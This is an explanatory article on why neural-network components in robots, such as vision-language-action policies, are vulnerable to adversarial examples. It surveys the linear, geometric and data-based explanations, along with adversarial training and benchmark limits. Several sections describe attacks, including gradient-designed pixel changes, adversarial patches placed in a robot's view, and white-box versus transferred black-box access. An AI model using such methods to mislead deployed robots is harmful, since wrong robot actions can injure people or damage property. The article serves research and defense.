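# Why learned robot components inherit the limits of neural-network training, and how attackers can exploit them

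## What a learned robot component is, and how a small input change can mislead it

A learned component is a part of a robot whose behaviour engineers fit to data instead of writing out as rules. It is usually a neural network, a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple cut-offs. The network contains thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A training program repeatedly adjusts the weights until the network's outputs on a set of examples come close to the correct ones. Engineers train object detectors for cars and warehouses this way, along with a growing number of policies, the functions that turn a robot's observations into actions.

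Networks like these have two well-documented weaknesses. They can fail when the scene differs from their training examples, and an attacker can often find a change to the input, sometimes too small for a person to notice, that turns a correct output into a wrong one. Programs that only label pictures have the same weaknesses, but when a robot acts on a wrong output, it can make an arm or a car move incorrectly.

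### One camera frame, two designs

A robot arm over a kitchen table is instructed to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. Its camera captures a frame, a grid of pixels that each have three numbers, for red, green and blue. In a conventional design, an object detector processes the frame first. The detector is a learned component that outputs a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. A planner takes the position of the box labelled "salad dressing" and computes a path for the gripper that avoids everything else on the table. A controller then turns the path into motor commands and corrects them many times a second using the measured joint angles. Engineers may well have written the planner and the controller by hand. If the detector labels a can of soup "salad dressing", the arm will put the soup in the basket even though the planner and the controller work correctly.

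A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a single network that takes a camera frame and a written instruction and outputs the robot's next movement. *OpenVLA* (Kim, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) describes one whose workings anyone can inspect. It takes one image of 224 by 224 pixels. Two vision encoders convert small squares of the image into lists of numbers, and a small connecting network translates those lists into the format that a language model uses for words. The language model, which has 7 billion parameters, then processes the image and instruction together and outputs seven numbers, each rounded to one of 256 levels. These numbers encode a small change in the gripper's position and orientation, and whether it opens or closes. The model runs about six times a second on one consumer graphics card. It never produces a list of objects that another program could check.

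Kim and colleagues started with a public vision-language model, which could already answer written questions about pictures, rather than with random weights. They then trained it further on 970,000 recorded robot demonstrations. This further training is called fine-tuning, and the original model is called the VLA's ancestor model.

The contrast is less sharp in real systems. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes most of the field as chains of modules, for instance one model that writes the next subtask in plain language and a second that turns the subtask into motion. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes later versions of OpenVLA that also take in a wrist camera and the robot's own joint state. The model also no longer has to be a specialised VLA. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues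 (2026) trained a general reasoning model, which also writes code and solves mathematics problems, to reason in text about the camera images and output the gripper's next position. The model chooses where the arm goes, but ordinary software outside it still works out the joint angles and drives the motors, so even here one model does not do quite everything.

### What training asks for, and what it leaves open

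Training starts from a sample of $N$ examples. Each pairs an input $x_i$, such as a photograph, with a correct output $y_i$, such as the label "bottle". A loss function $L$ measures how far the network's output is from the correct one, and training searches for the weights $\theta$ with the lowest average loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(\theta, x_i, y_i)$$

For a policy that learns from demonstrations, $x_i$ is what the sensors recorded at one moment and $y_i$ is what the human operator made the robot do at that moment. The formula trains the policy to imitate whatever the sample contains, sensible or not. Kim and colleagues saw this problem with one of their datasets, in which every demonstration began with a recorded action of all zeros. A policy trained on it kept predicting zeros, and the robot froze. They deleted the first step of each demonstration, which eliminated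 most of the freezing.

The average loss depends only on the examples in the training sample. Two networks can have the same loss on all $N$ examples but give different outputs for a photograph taken at dusk, and if the sample has no such photographs, the formula does not favor either network. Researchers call a difference between the training data and the data a model receives in use a distribution shift. A new lamp or a moved camera is enough to cause one. Networks often still work well after such changes, but engineers discover this by observing them after training, because the training objective does not require it.

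A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which its answer changes from one class to another. The average loss also doesn't measure how far each training input $x_i$ could move before crossing this boundary, because it depends only on the output at $x_i$ itself. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a drawing of two groups of points that a straight line separates without error. A small square around each point represents all the slightly altered versions of that input, and the line cuts through several of the squares. A boundary that avoided every square would have to bend much more, and ordinary training doesn't require it.

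A network could in principle have a decision boundary that resists small input changes. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) cites a theorem that a network with one sufficiently large hidden layer can approximate any function, including one that resists such changes. But the theorem does not guarantee that training will find that function, and the paper notes that standard training does not require this resistance.

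### The discovery of adversarial examples

In 2004, Nilesh Dalvi and others observed that spammers could get past simple learned filters by adding innocent words to their messages. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that the best image classifiers of the day failed under changes that people could barely see. They searched for the smallest change to a photograph that would make the network output a wrong label of their choosing, and found one for every network and every image they tried. In one set of randomly chosen pictures, the network labelled all the altered versions "ostrich", with an average change of about 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. They named such inputs adversarial examples. The term now covers any input that someone has altered on purpose, often very slightly, to make a model give a wrong output.

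Designed changes mislead a network far more effectively than random noise does. The researchers added so much noise to images of handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, and a network still classified 51% correctly. Designed changes about one sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. A robot's developers therefore learn almost nothing about designed changes by testing with noisy cameras, however long they test.

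The other surprise was transfer, when an attack designed on one model also works on another. Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 digit images into two halves and trained separate networks on each, so the networks shared no training images. Examples built against a network from the first half caused an error rate of only 5.9% on a similar network from the second, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the designed changes by a little over half, the error rate rose to 43%, while equally large noise caused only 2.7%. Szegedy and colleagues tentatively suggested that adversarial examples sit in tiny, improbable pockets scattered densely among ordinary inputs, much as the rational numbers lie among the reals.

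### The linear explanation, with numbers

Goodfellow and colleagues thought the pockets were unnecessary. Their explanation needs only addition, and it works for the simplest classifier there is.

A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose that a positive total, or score, means "bottle" and a negative one means "not bottle". If someone adds a change $\eta$ to the image $x$, the new score is

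$$w^{\top}(x+\eta) = w^{\top}x + w^{\top}\eta$$

so the score moves by $w^{\top}\eta$. Suppose also that no single value may change by more than $\epsilon$. This limit is the perturbation budget, the largest change that the attack may make, and a stated norm, or measure of size, has to go with it. Here the norm is the largest change to any one value. The most damaging choice moves every value by the full $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its weight, so that all the small effects push the same way. With $n$ values and an average weight of size $m$, the score shifts by $\epsilon m n$. The budget per value stays fixed while the shift grows with the number of values.

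Take a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has $32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3{,}072$ values between 0 and 1. Let every weight be either $+0.05$ or $-0.05$, and let the budget be 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps of brightness in an ordinary digital image. The worst change shifts the score by

$$3{,}072 \times 0.05 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 4.8$$

Now let a coin toss decide whether each value goes up or down by the same 8/255. Most of the effects cancel. The typical shift, its standard deviation, is

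$$\sqrt{3{,}072} \times 0.05 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.09$$

The two changes are the same size in every pixel, but one has about 55 times the effect of the other. That factor is the square root of 3,072. For the 224-by-224 images that OpenVLA takes, the same calculation gives about 388.

Whether a shift of 4.8 matters depends on the starting score. If the image scored 50, the label would not change. But suppose it scores 2.4, which the usual conversion of scores to probabilities turns into 92% confidence in "bottle". The worst change lowers the score to −2.4 and the confidence to 8%. Half the budget, four steps of brightness, is enough to bring the image to the decision boundary. A random change would need to be about 28 times its typical strength to do the same. So a classifier can be confident about an image very close to the boundary, because confidence depends on the score, while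 distance depends on the score divided by the sum of the weights' sizes.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for small input changes to mislead them. Designers choose components that behave almost linearly because they make training easier. To test the argument, the researchers altered images using only a linear approximation of each network's loss, a method that should have failed if the networks were strongly curved. On a large photograph classifier, a change about the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image altered the label of the example they show. On the digit images, a much larger budget of 0.25, which is visible but leaves the digits readable, raised one deep network's error rate to 89.4%.

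Networks trained on digits with random noise added still misclassified 86% to 90% of adversarial examples. Training the same kind of network on adversarial examples instead reduced that error rate to 17.9%.

The linear account also offers an explanation for why adversarial examples transfer between models. Models that learn the same task tend to end up with similar weights, so a direction that harms one will often harm another. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial example built for the deep network, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. For a much less linear type of model, the match with the deep network in such cases was 54.3%. This is decent evidence that near-linear behaviour explains much of the transfer, but the researchers conceded that their hypothesis left some of the shared mistakes unexplained.

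### What an attacker may change and know

An attacker who can edit the image file can change every pixel by up to 8/255, but someone standing next to a robot usually can't edit that file. A more practical tool for that person is an adversarial patch, a visible printed or rendered pattern designed to mislead a model when it is in view. A patch may change the pixels it covers drastically, but its area is limited. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, for example, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who can place one fixed patch in the robot's view but cannot alter the model's parameters or command the robot.

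The attacker's access to the model matters as much as the size of the input change. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate which changes do harm. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the parameters. They must either try inputs and watch the outputs, or develop the attack on a substitute model and rely on it also working on the target. In *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI*, Xing, Li and colleagues (2025) add a grey-box case for partial access. They observe that full access is common with open-source robot systems, because attackers can download the parameters.

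Mądry and colleagues tested how much an attacker gains from access to the model, using a classifier of small colour photographs that they had trained to resist attack. With no attack, it classified 87.3% of test images correctly, which is its clean accuracy. Under the strongest white-box attack they tried, with a budget of 8/255, accuracy fell to 45.8%. This second figure is the robust accuracy, and it holds only for the attacks tried. Accuracy was 64.2% when they built the attack on an independently trained copy of the network, and about 86% when they built it on an ordinarily trained version. Attacks built without access to the model were therefore much less effective, at least against a model trained to resist them.

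### Training against the worst case

The same researchers wrote the repair into the training objective. For a sample of $N$ examples it becomes:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\; \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i)$$

This is the earlier formula with a change $\delta_i$ added to each input $x_i$. The size of the change, measured by the chosen norm, may not exceed the budget $\epsilon$. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed change with the highest loss for each example. The outer minimum is training, which must now lower the loss at these changed inputs instead of at the originals. Researchers call this adversarial training. In practice, they alter each training input with an attack, keep the correct output, and train on the result.

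If training could drive this quantity close to zero, and the result carried over to new examples of the same kind, hardly any allowed change would fool the network. That guarantee would have two limits that matter for robots. First, it would cover only the budget and norm chosen in advance, so a model that withstands faint changes to every pixel is not guaranteed to withstand a patch. Second, the average is still taken over the training examples, so the objective accounts for distance from the decision boundary but does not address distribution shift. Even where adversarial training works, it also reduces accuracy on unaltered inputs. The photograph classifier reached 95.2% accuracy on these with ordinary training, about eight points more than with adversarial training.

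### When each output changes the next input

All these results concern single images. A robot works in closed loop, where each action changes what it observes next. Wang and colleagues write this as a pair of equations:

$$a_t = f(x_t, l), \qquad s_{t+1} = \mathcal{T}(s_t, a_t)$$

At time $t$, the policy $f$ turns the image $x_t$ and the instruction $l$ into an action $a_t$. The action changes the world's state $s_t$ according to the physics $\mathcal{T}$, and the camera records the new state. A bad action can move the arm somewhere that no demonstration covered, where the next action is likely to be worse. It can also be harmless, if the next frame shows the gripper slightly off target and the policy corrects the error. We cannot predict which will happen from error rates on single frames.

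A learned robot component can perform worse even without an attacker. Kim and colleagues compressed OpenVLA to save memory, using 8-bit numbers for its weights. On recorded data, this version predicted actions about as accurately as a 4-bit version, but on the real robot it succeeded in 58.1% of trials, compared with 71.9% for the 4-bit version. The 8-bit version ran more slowly, and the delay changed how the arm moved between decisions. When they made every version wait for each movement to finish, the gap disappeared. Robots are therefore better judged by task success rate, the share of trials in which the robot completes its task, than by prediction accuracy on recorded data.

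### LIBERO, and what it measures

Many of those success rates come from *LIBERO*, a set of 130 simulated household manipulation tasks that Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built to study how a robot learns tasks one after another without forgetting the earlier ones. Each task comes with a written instruction, a starting layout, 50 demonstrations that people recorded by steering the simulated arm, and a goal that the simulator can check, such as whether one object is inside another.

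VLA researchers mostly use 40 of these tasks and ignore the original purpose. The 40 tasks form four suites of ten. Spatial varies the layout, Object varies the thing to pick up, Goal varies what to do with the same objects, and Long contains tasks with several stages. Researchers usually fine-tune a policy on the demonstrations and then run each task 50 times, for 2,000 trials in all.

Scores above 90% on LIBERO are common, but they show less than they seem to. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks are the training tasks with the objects shifted by amounts too small to see. When they replaced the salad dressing with a can of alphabet soup, the policy picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the gripper still closed where it had been. Tang and colleagues compare two published scores for π0.5, a widely used VLA, which reached 96.9% on LIBERO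 but only 0.75% when the scene stayed the same and the instruction named a different task. Their own reasoning model scored 74.4% on the standard tasks and 57.4% on the changed ones, so not every learned policy fails this badly when the instruction changes.

LIBERO-Plus, another extension, alters the camera, lighting, wording and four other conditions across 10,030 test tasks. The policy in *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks at the easiest level and 56.3% of those at the hardest.

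A standard LIBERO score thus measures how reliably a policy repeats practised tasks in familiar scenes. An attack may therefore defeat a policy that would also have failed if the bottle had been moved slightly. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful whenever the episode fails. Some episodes fail without any attack, so their success rate means little without the failure rate on unattacked episodes for comparison.

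### What remains in dispute

Researchers still disagree about what causes adversarial examples. Some attribute them to near-linear behaviour in neural networks, and others to the high dimensionality of the inputs, the training data, or gradient descent and the representations it produces. This uncertainty also appears in the robotics literature, where Xing and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to near-linear behaviour in one passage of their survey and to the non-linearity of neural networks in another. The cause matters in practice because a flaw in the data calls for different data, while there might be no training method that fixes a problem caused by high dimensionality.

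Researchers also disagree about how much the weakness matters for real robots. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued that papers on defences had mostly studied abstract games with no specific security concern behind them. Ian Goodfellow, who had proposed the linear explanation four years earlier, was a co-author. Their objection has some force for a kitchen robot, because a person who wants it to drop the bottle could cover the camera and, judging by the LIBERO evidence, it may well drop the bottle even without an attack.

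## The view that high-dimensional inputs make the weakness hard to avoid

According to the linear explanation, the weakness comes from how networks are built. Some researchers have argued, more pessimistically, that because a photograph has so many adjustable values, any classifier that makes even a few mistakes must make one close to almost every photograph. If they are right, no new architecture or training method will remove the weakness unless it also removes nearly all ordinary errors.

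### Why most points lie near a boundary

The argument rests on concentration of measure: almost all of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies in a thin band around the equator, wherever we choose to draw the equator. On an ordinary globe, half of the surface lies more than 30 degrees from the equator. But on a sphere of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions, a random point typically lies only about $1/\sqrt{n}$ above or below it. With 3,072 dimensions, one for each value in a small colour image, that distance is 0.018.

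Now let a classifier label one half of this sphere "bottle" and the other half "not bottle". Nearly every point sits in the thin band along the boundary, so nearly every point is a short step from the other label. A more crooked boundary doesn't help, because of all regions that cover half the sphere, a plain hemisphere has the fewest points close to it. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, use this to show that the share of the sphere farther than $\epsilon$ from such a region is at most

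$$\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}}\; e^{-(n-1)\epsilon^2/2}$$

For 3,072 dimensions and a step of 0.1, that is about one point in seven million. Two random points on the same sphere are typically 1.4 apart.

### Two spheres, and no errors in 20 million tries

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues built a task simple enough to check this against real networks in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018). The network had to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3, both in 500 dimensions. One network, trained on 50 million points, made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. A deliberate search along the inner sphere still found errors, on average only 0.18 from a random starting point, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

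They then proved a limit that holds for any model on this task. If a model classifies a share $p$ of the inner sphere correctly, the average distance to its nearest error is at most roughly

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. At 99% accuracy in 500 dimensions the limit is about 0.10. To double it, a model would have to cut its errors from one in 100 to about one in 600,000. The researchers trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with 29 million parameters, and all of them came close to the limit. Their boundaries were about as good as their error rates allowed.

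The theorem applies only when the points are spread evenly over the sphere and the classifier makes some errors. A classifier that measures the distance from the centre makes no errors and has no adversarial examples. One of the networks, a small one that squares its hidden values, learned this solution when it had unlimited training data. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) also describes a method that gives a near-perfect robust classifier for the two spheres.

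On handwritten digits, the geometry was much less restrictive. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the digits and lay an average of 6.59 from a digit. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had its errors only 1.3 away, so something other than geometry was bringing them that close.

### From spheres to photographs

Shafahi and colleagues extended the argument to images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. Take any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of all possible images. The probability that a random image from this class either gets a wrong label or lies within a distance $\epsilon$ of one that does is at least

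$$1 - U_c\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the straight-line length of the change, and $U_c$ is the highest density of the class relative to a uniform distribution over all possible images.

The strength of the guarantee depends heavily on $U_c$. A change of 8/255 to each of 3,072 values has a length of 1.74. If a class were spread evenly over all possible images, $U_c$ would be 1, and all but about one in two billion of its images would be within that distance of an error. If the images instead never used the top 1% of the brightness range but were otherwise spread evenly, $U_c$ would be $0.99^{-3072}$, or about 26 trillion. The formula's lower bound on the fraction of vulnerable images would then be far below zero, so it would guarantee nothing, though the class might still be vulnerable. Real photographs cluster far more tightly than this because neighbouring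 pixels nearly match. The guarantee is also weaker when the limit applies to the change in each value separately, as it does in most experiments.

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) instead assumes that a smooth function, called a generator, turns $d$ random numbers from the bell curve into an image. The random numbers obey concentration of measure, and because the function is smooth, a small change to them makes only a small change to the image. If the generator never stretches distances by more than a factor $L$, and no class covers more than half of the images, then over 80% of images lie within $2L$ of one with a different label. After rescaling, a typical image has a length of about $\sqrt{d}$. With $L = 1$, the smallest harmful change to those images is therefore at most about 20% of a typical image's length when $d$ is 100, and 2% when $d$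 is 10,000. The same reasoning shows that two accurate classifiers must share harmful changes, which would explain why attacks transfer even between models with quite different weights.

Fawzi and colleagues also compared the limit with real networks, using a generator with 100 random inputs that they had trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes. For a quarter of the images, the theorem guarantees a harmful change no longer than a tenth of the image's length. Ordinary networks failed at about 0.02% of the length, and an adversarially trained one at 0.2%. These changes are 50 to 500 times smaller than the theorem's limit, though Fawzi and colleagues acknowledge that the limit may be loose.

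Shafahi and colleagues themselves doubted that dimension is the main cause. They enlarged handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and proved that the best achievable robustness grows with the image's size. Ordinary training still produced less robust classifiers on the larger digits, and they blamed the training method. They also found CIFAR-10 photographs far easier to attack than enlarged digits of almost the same dimension (3,072 values against 3,136). They concluded that the complexity of the images matters more than their size, and that the question in their title is "ill-posed".

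### Networks with random weights

Another line of proofs makes the strong assumption that the network's weights are random, but assumes nothing about the images. Earlier proofs covered fully connected networks, in which each unit receives every output of the previous layer. But most vision systems of the last decade were convolutional, meaning they apply the same small set of weights at each position in the image.

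Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks*, proved that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples too. Weights drawn from a bell curve have no preferred direction, so rotating the list of numbers at every position of the input in the same way leaves the odds of each label unchanged. In the simplest case, half of all rotations of an input get one label and half get the other. Because of concentration of measure, some very small rotation is nearly always enough to switch the label. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that an even smaller change is enough, roughly the input's length divided by the square root of its number of values. This is essentially the smallest possible change. For a 224-by-224 colour image, it is about 1/388 of the length,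 up to a constant factor. The proof covers networks of fixed depth with smooth components and shows that one step along the gradient usually finds the change.

Only an untrained network has weights like these. Its labels are close to random, so it has no correct answers to lose, and training then destroys the symmetry on which the proofs depend. The proofs do show that a standard design has this sensitivity before it has processed any data, which is evidence against blaming the data alone. They don't address whether training has to leave the sensitivity in place.

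### Measuring the set of images that a network labels "cat"

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied trained networks. Photographs of cats may occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, but a network may label a much larger part "cat". They defined a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of inputs that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence.

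To sample this set, they began with images of pure random noise. They adjusted the pixels of each one, step by step, in the direction that raised the network's confidence in the class, and stopped when it passed 90%. For the CIFAR-10 networks they collected about a million samples. They then measured how many directions the samples varied in, using the participation ratio:

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

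Each $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along one of their principal directions. If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10. If they vary in only two directions, and one has nine times the variance of the other, the ratio is about 1.2. A second measure compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, which are almost equal in high dimensions. With a realistic number of samples, this measure underestimates the dimension, so its values are lower bounds.

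| Model and images | Values per image | Participation ratio, network | Participation ratio, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Most robust networks, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| Ordinary network, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, small images, "cat" | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

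The neighbour-based measure gave a dimension of at least 500 for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network and about 20 for the photographs. Because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks confidently assign exponentially many images to a class in which no person would put them.

To connect dimension with distance, they modelled the set as an ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions inside a space with $D$. The expected squared distance from a random image $x$ to the ellipsoid $\mathcal{E}$ is

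$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{dist}(x,\mathcal{E})^2\big] \approx \frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left\{0,\; \sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}} - R_{\mathrm{eff}}\right\}^2$$

Each dimension the ellipsoid lacks adds one sixth to the expected squared distance between it and the image, because one sixth is the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. The second term matters only when the ellipsoid's average radius $R_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is too small to reach the image. In the paper's simulation with 3,072 values, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. This drop is in the direction the view predicts, but it is not enough by itself to explain the weakness, since an attack with a budget of 8/255 has a squared length of at most about 3.

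The main test used 18 CIFAR-10 networks whose robust accuracy ranged from 0% to above 70%. As the hypothesis predicts, the more robust networks had lower-dimensional sets, although nobody had trained them for that. The squared distance from random noise to the set was near zero for the highest-dimensional sets and about 600 for the lowest-dimensional ones. Distances from real photographs were slightly shorter and followed the same pattern. In the most robust networks, a few of the lowest-dimensional classes produced samples that a person could recognise as a deer, a dog or a horse. Nearly all the other samples looked like noise.

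This is the best evidence for the geometric view, but the method is somewhat biased towards it. Random noise already varies in all 3,072 directions. If a network reaches 90% confidence after a tiny adjustment, the sample is still mostly noise, so its participation ratio will be near 3,072 almost automatically. Some of the correlation between dimension and distance is therefore built into the method. The comparison also represents human recognition too narrowly, because it includes only the photographs in a dataset, while people also recognise cats in grainy pictures and pencil sketches. Even so, a very small change can make a network confidently classify noise as a cat, however dimension is measured.

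The correlation doesn't show what causes the robustness, either. Adversarial training pushes the decision boundary away from the training images, which could shrink these sets as a side effect. A better test would shrink the sets directly and see whether robustness improves. Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, did something similar inside the network. They trained each hidden layer to draw images of the same class together relative to images of other classes. Their networks withstood attack better than ordinary ones, but the main tests used digits and small greyscale photographs, with a simple one-step attack and random noise.

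The result for CLIP matters most for robots. OpenAI trained this public model to match images with captions, so it has no fixed list of classes. Training on a huge and varied collection of images did not remove the weakness. Salvatore and colleagues counted an image as belonging to a caption if its similarity score was at least 0.6. This standard is strict enough to exclude ordinary photographs, since real photographs usually score about 0.3 and noise about 0.25. The sampled sets still varied in about 90% of the available directions, and a caption of random letters gave the same result as "a photo of a bedroom".

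### People, and classes that lie far apart

People also receive high-dimensional images, but the changes that mislead networks seldom mislead people. Fawzi and colleagues accept that if human vision does withstand small changes, natural images can't come from a smooth generator with very many random inputs, and the strong form of their theorem doesn't apply to those images.

The human example is a little weaker than it looks, because attackers design their changes using a network's parameters and nobody can do the same with a brain. The fair comparison is with attacks that transfer from another model. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) also reports, from informal observation, that changes within the 8/255 budget that fooled one unusually robust model "not infrequently" altered what people saw. But according to *A New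 Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), most studies that compare people and models find that they diverge systematically, even when people have unlimited time to look.

There is also direct evidence that image classes are far enough apart for a classifier to resist small changes. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance between the closest images of different classes in four datasets. In CIFAR-10, any two images from different classes differed by at least 0.21 in at least one value, almost seven times the usual attack budget of 0.031. In the other three datasets, the gap was at least three times the budget after they removed a few duplicates and very noisy images. *OCCAM* (2024) found similar gaps between the 200 classes of another dataset.

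Yang and colleagues then proved that such gaps are sufficient for a robust classifier to exist. If every image of one class is at least $2r$ from every image of another, a classifier can give each input the label of the nearest class, and no change smaller than $r$ will take an image past the halfway point. For CIFAR-10, that would allow changes of about 27/255. The proof doesn't provide a robust classifier that can be used in practice, because the rule needs to know every image that belongs to a class and a training set contains only a sample. The theories about gradient descent address why training usually fails to find one.

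Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, reconcile this with the impossibility theorems. A robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has most of its images in an exponentially small part of the space. If every class does, and these parts are far enough apart, a robust classifier must exist. They describe such a dataset on a sphere, for which $U_c$ is infinite, so the guarantee of Shafahi and colleagues does not rule out a robust classifier. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) makes the same objection more simply, noting that most points in a high-dimensional region lie near its edge but natural images may all lie near the middle.

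The theorems are correct, but they limit what any classifier can do only when the data is as spread out as they assume, and photographs don't seem to be. Mądry and colleagues' results also count against the strong version of the view, that making fewer errors is the only way to become more robust. Their adversarially trained classifier made more than twice as many errors on unaltered photographs as the ordinary one, yet it was much more robust. This objection doesn't apply to the measurements by Salvatore and colleagues, which describe networks as people actually train them and don't depend on a claim about every possible classifier.

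### What the view predicts for a robot's camera model

OpenVLA's camera frames have 150,528 values, the same number as CLIP's, and one of its two vision encoders also learned by matching images with text. If that encoder resembles CLIP, some faint change to almost any frame should move its output towards an unrelated description, even in a familiar kitchen where the robot never fails. Recording more demonstrations would not help unless training on them also shrank the sets. The results with enlarged digits suggest that a sharper camera would not necessarily make the weakness worse. If the correlation across the 18 networks extends to robots, developers could compare encoders by dimension before running them on a robot.

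These are inferences, because Salvatore and colleagues did not test any robot policies. A policy also outputs movements instead of class labels, and it may correct a small error when it runs in closed loop.

The view explains much less about patches. Shafahi and colleagues prove a theorem about attacks that change only a few values. If a class were spread evenly over all possible images, an attack could succeed on nearly every frame by changing about 1,200 of its 150,528 values. But the attacker in this theorem can choose which values to change, anywhere in the picture, separately for each frame. A patch taped to the table stays in one place and has to work in every frame as the arm and the light move.

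## The view that the weakness comes from the training data

Some researchers attribute the weakness to the training data rather than to geometry, and they offer two different explanations. The first is that training sets contain patterns that predict the label well but that an attacker can easily alter. A network trained for accuracy should use these fragile patterns, because they work on ordinary photographs. The second is that the network has too few examples to learn a robust classifier, or is too small, or is trained too briefly. The explanations differ on whether more photographs of the same kind would help. If the fragile patterns really do predict the label, they will still do so in a larger training set, whereas a shortage of examples should ease as the set grows.

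### A training set that looks mislabelled

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued for fragile patterns. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, for instance a score for how furry it looks. Take two classes, with the label $y$ equal to $+1$ or $-1$, and scale the feature so that its average over all images is zero. The feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

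$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,f(x)\,\big] > 0$$

It is robust if this remains true after the most damaging change within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A non-robust feature is one that helps a network predict the correct label but that an attacker can change to indicate a wrong one. For example, if a faint texture scores 0.3 on average in the direction of the correct label and an attacker can shift it by 0.5 in the opposite direction, the average becomes −0.2 and the texture indicates the wrong class. Ordinary training does not discourage a network from using the texture, because using it lowers the average loss.

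To test whether real photographs contain such features, the researchers picked a new class for each training image in CIFAR-10. They altered the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, then changed the label to match. A picture of a dog, with changes too faint to notice, might now carry the label "cat". To a person, the whole set looked mislabelled. The researchers then trained a new network from scratch on this set and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

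The new network learned something about real cats, which it should not have done if the faint changes had only exploited quirks of the first network. When the researchers had picked the new classes at random, it classified 63.3% of the unaltered photographs correctly. Guessing would give 10%, and a network trained on the original set reached 95.3%. On a restricted version of ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the new network reached 87.9%, compared with 96.6% for ordinary training.

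Even with random labels, a network could learn from robust features. Goh (2019) investigated this possibility in *Robust Feature Leakage*. Suppose a robust feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attack can shift it by 0.1. The feature is at first uncorrelated with the new label, but the attack shifts it by 0.1 towards that label in every image. This creates a small correlation that a network could learn from. Goh found that such correlations could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of an accuracy of 88%.

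A second version of the experiment closes the loophole. It gives every image of a given class the same wrong label, so all the dogs might be labelled "cat". The robust feature keeps almost its full strength in the altered images but now indicates the wrong answer, so a network that learned from it would do worse than chance on real photographs. The new network nevertheless reached 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the restricted ImageNet. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both versions on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% for the first and 33.4% for the second.

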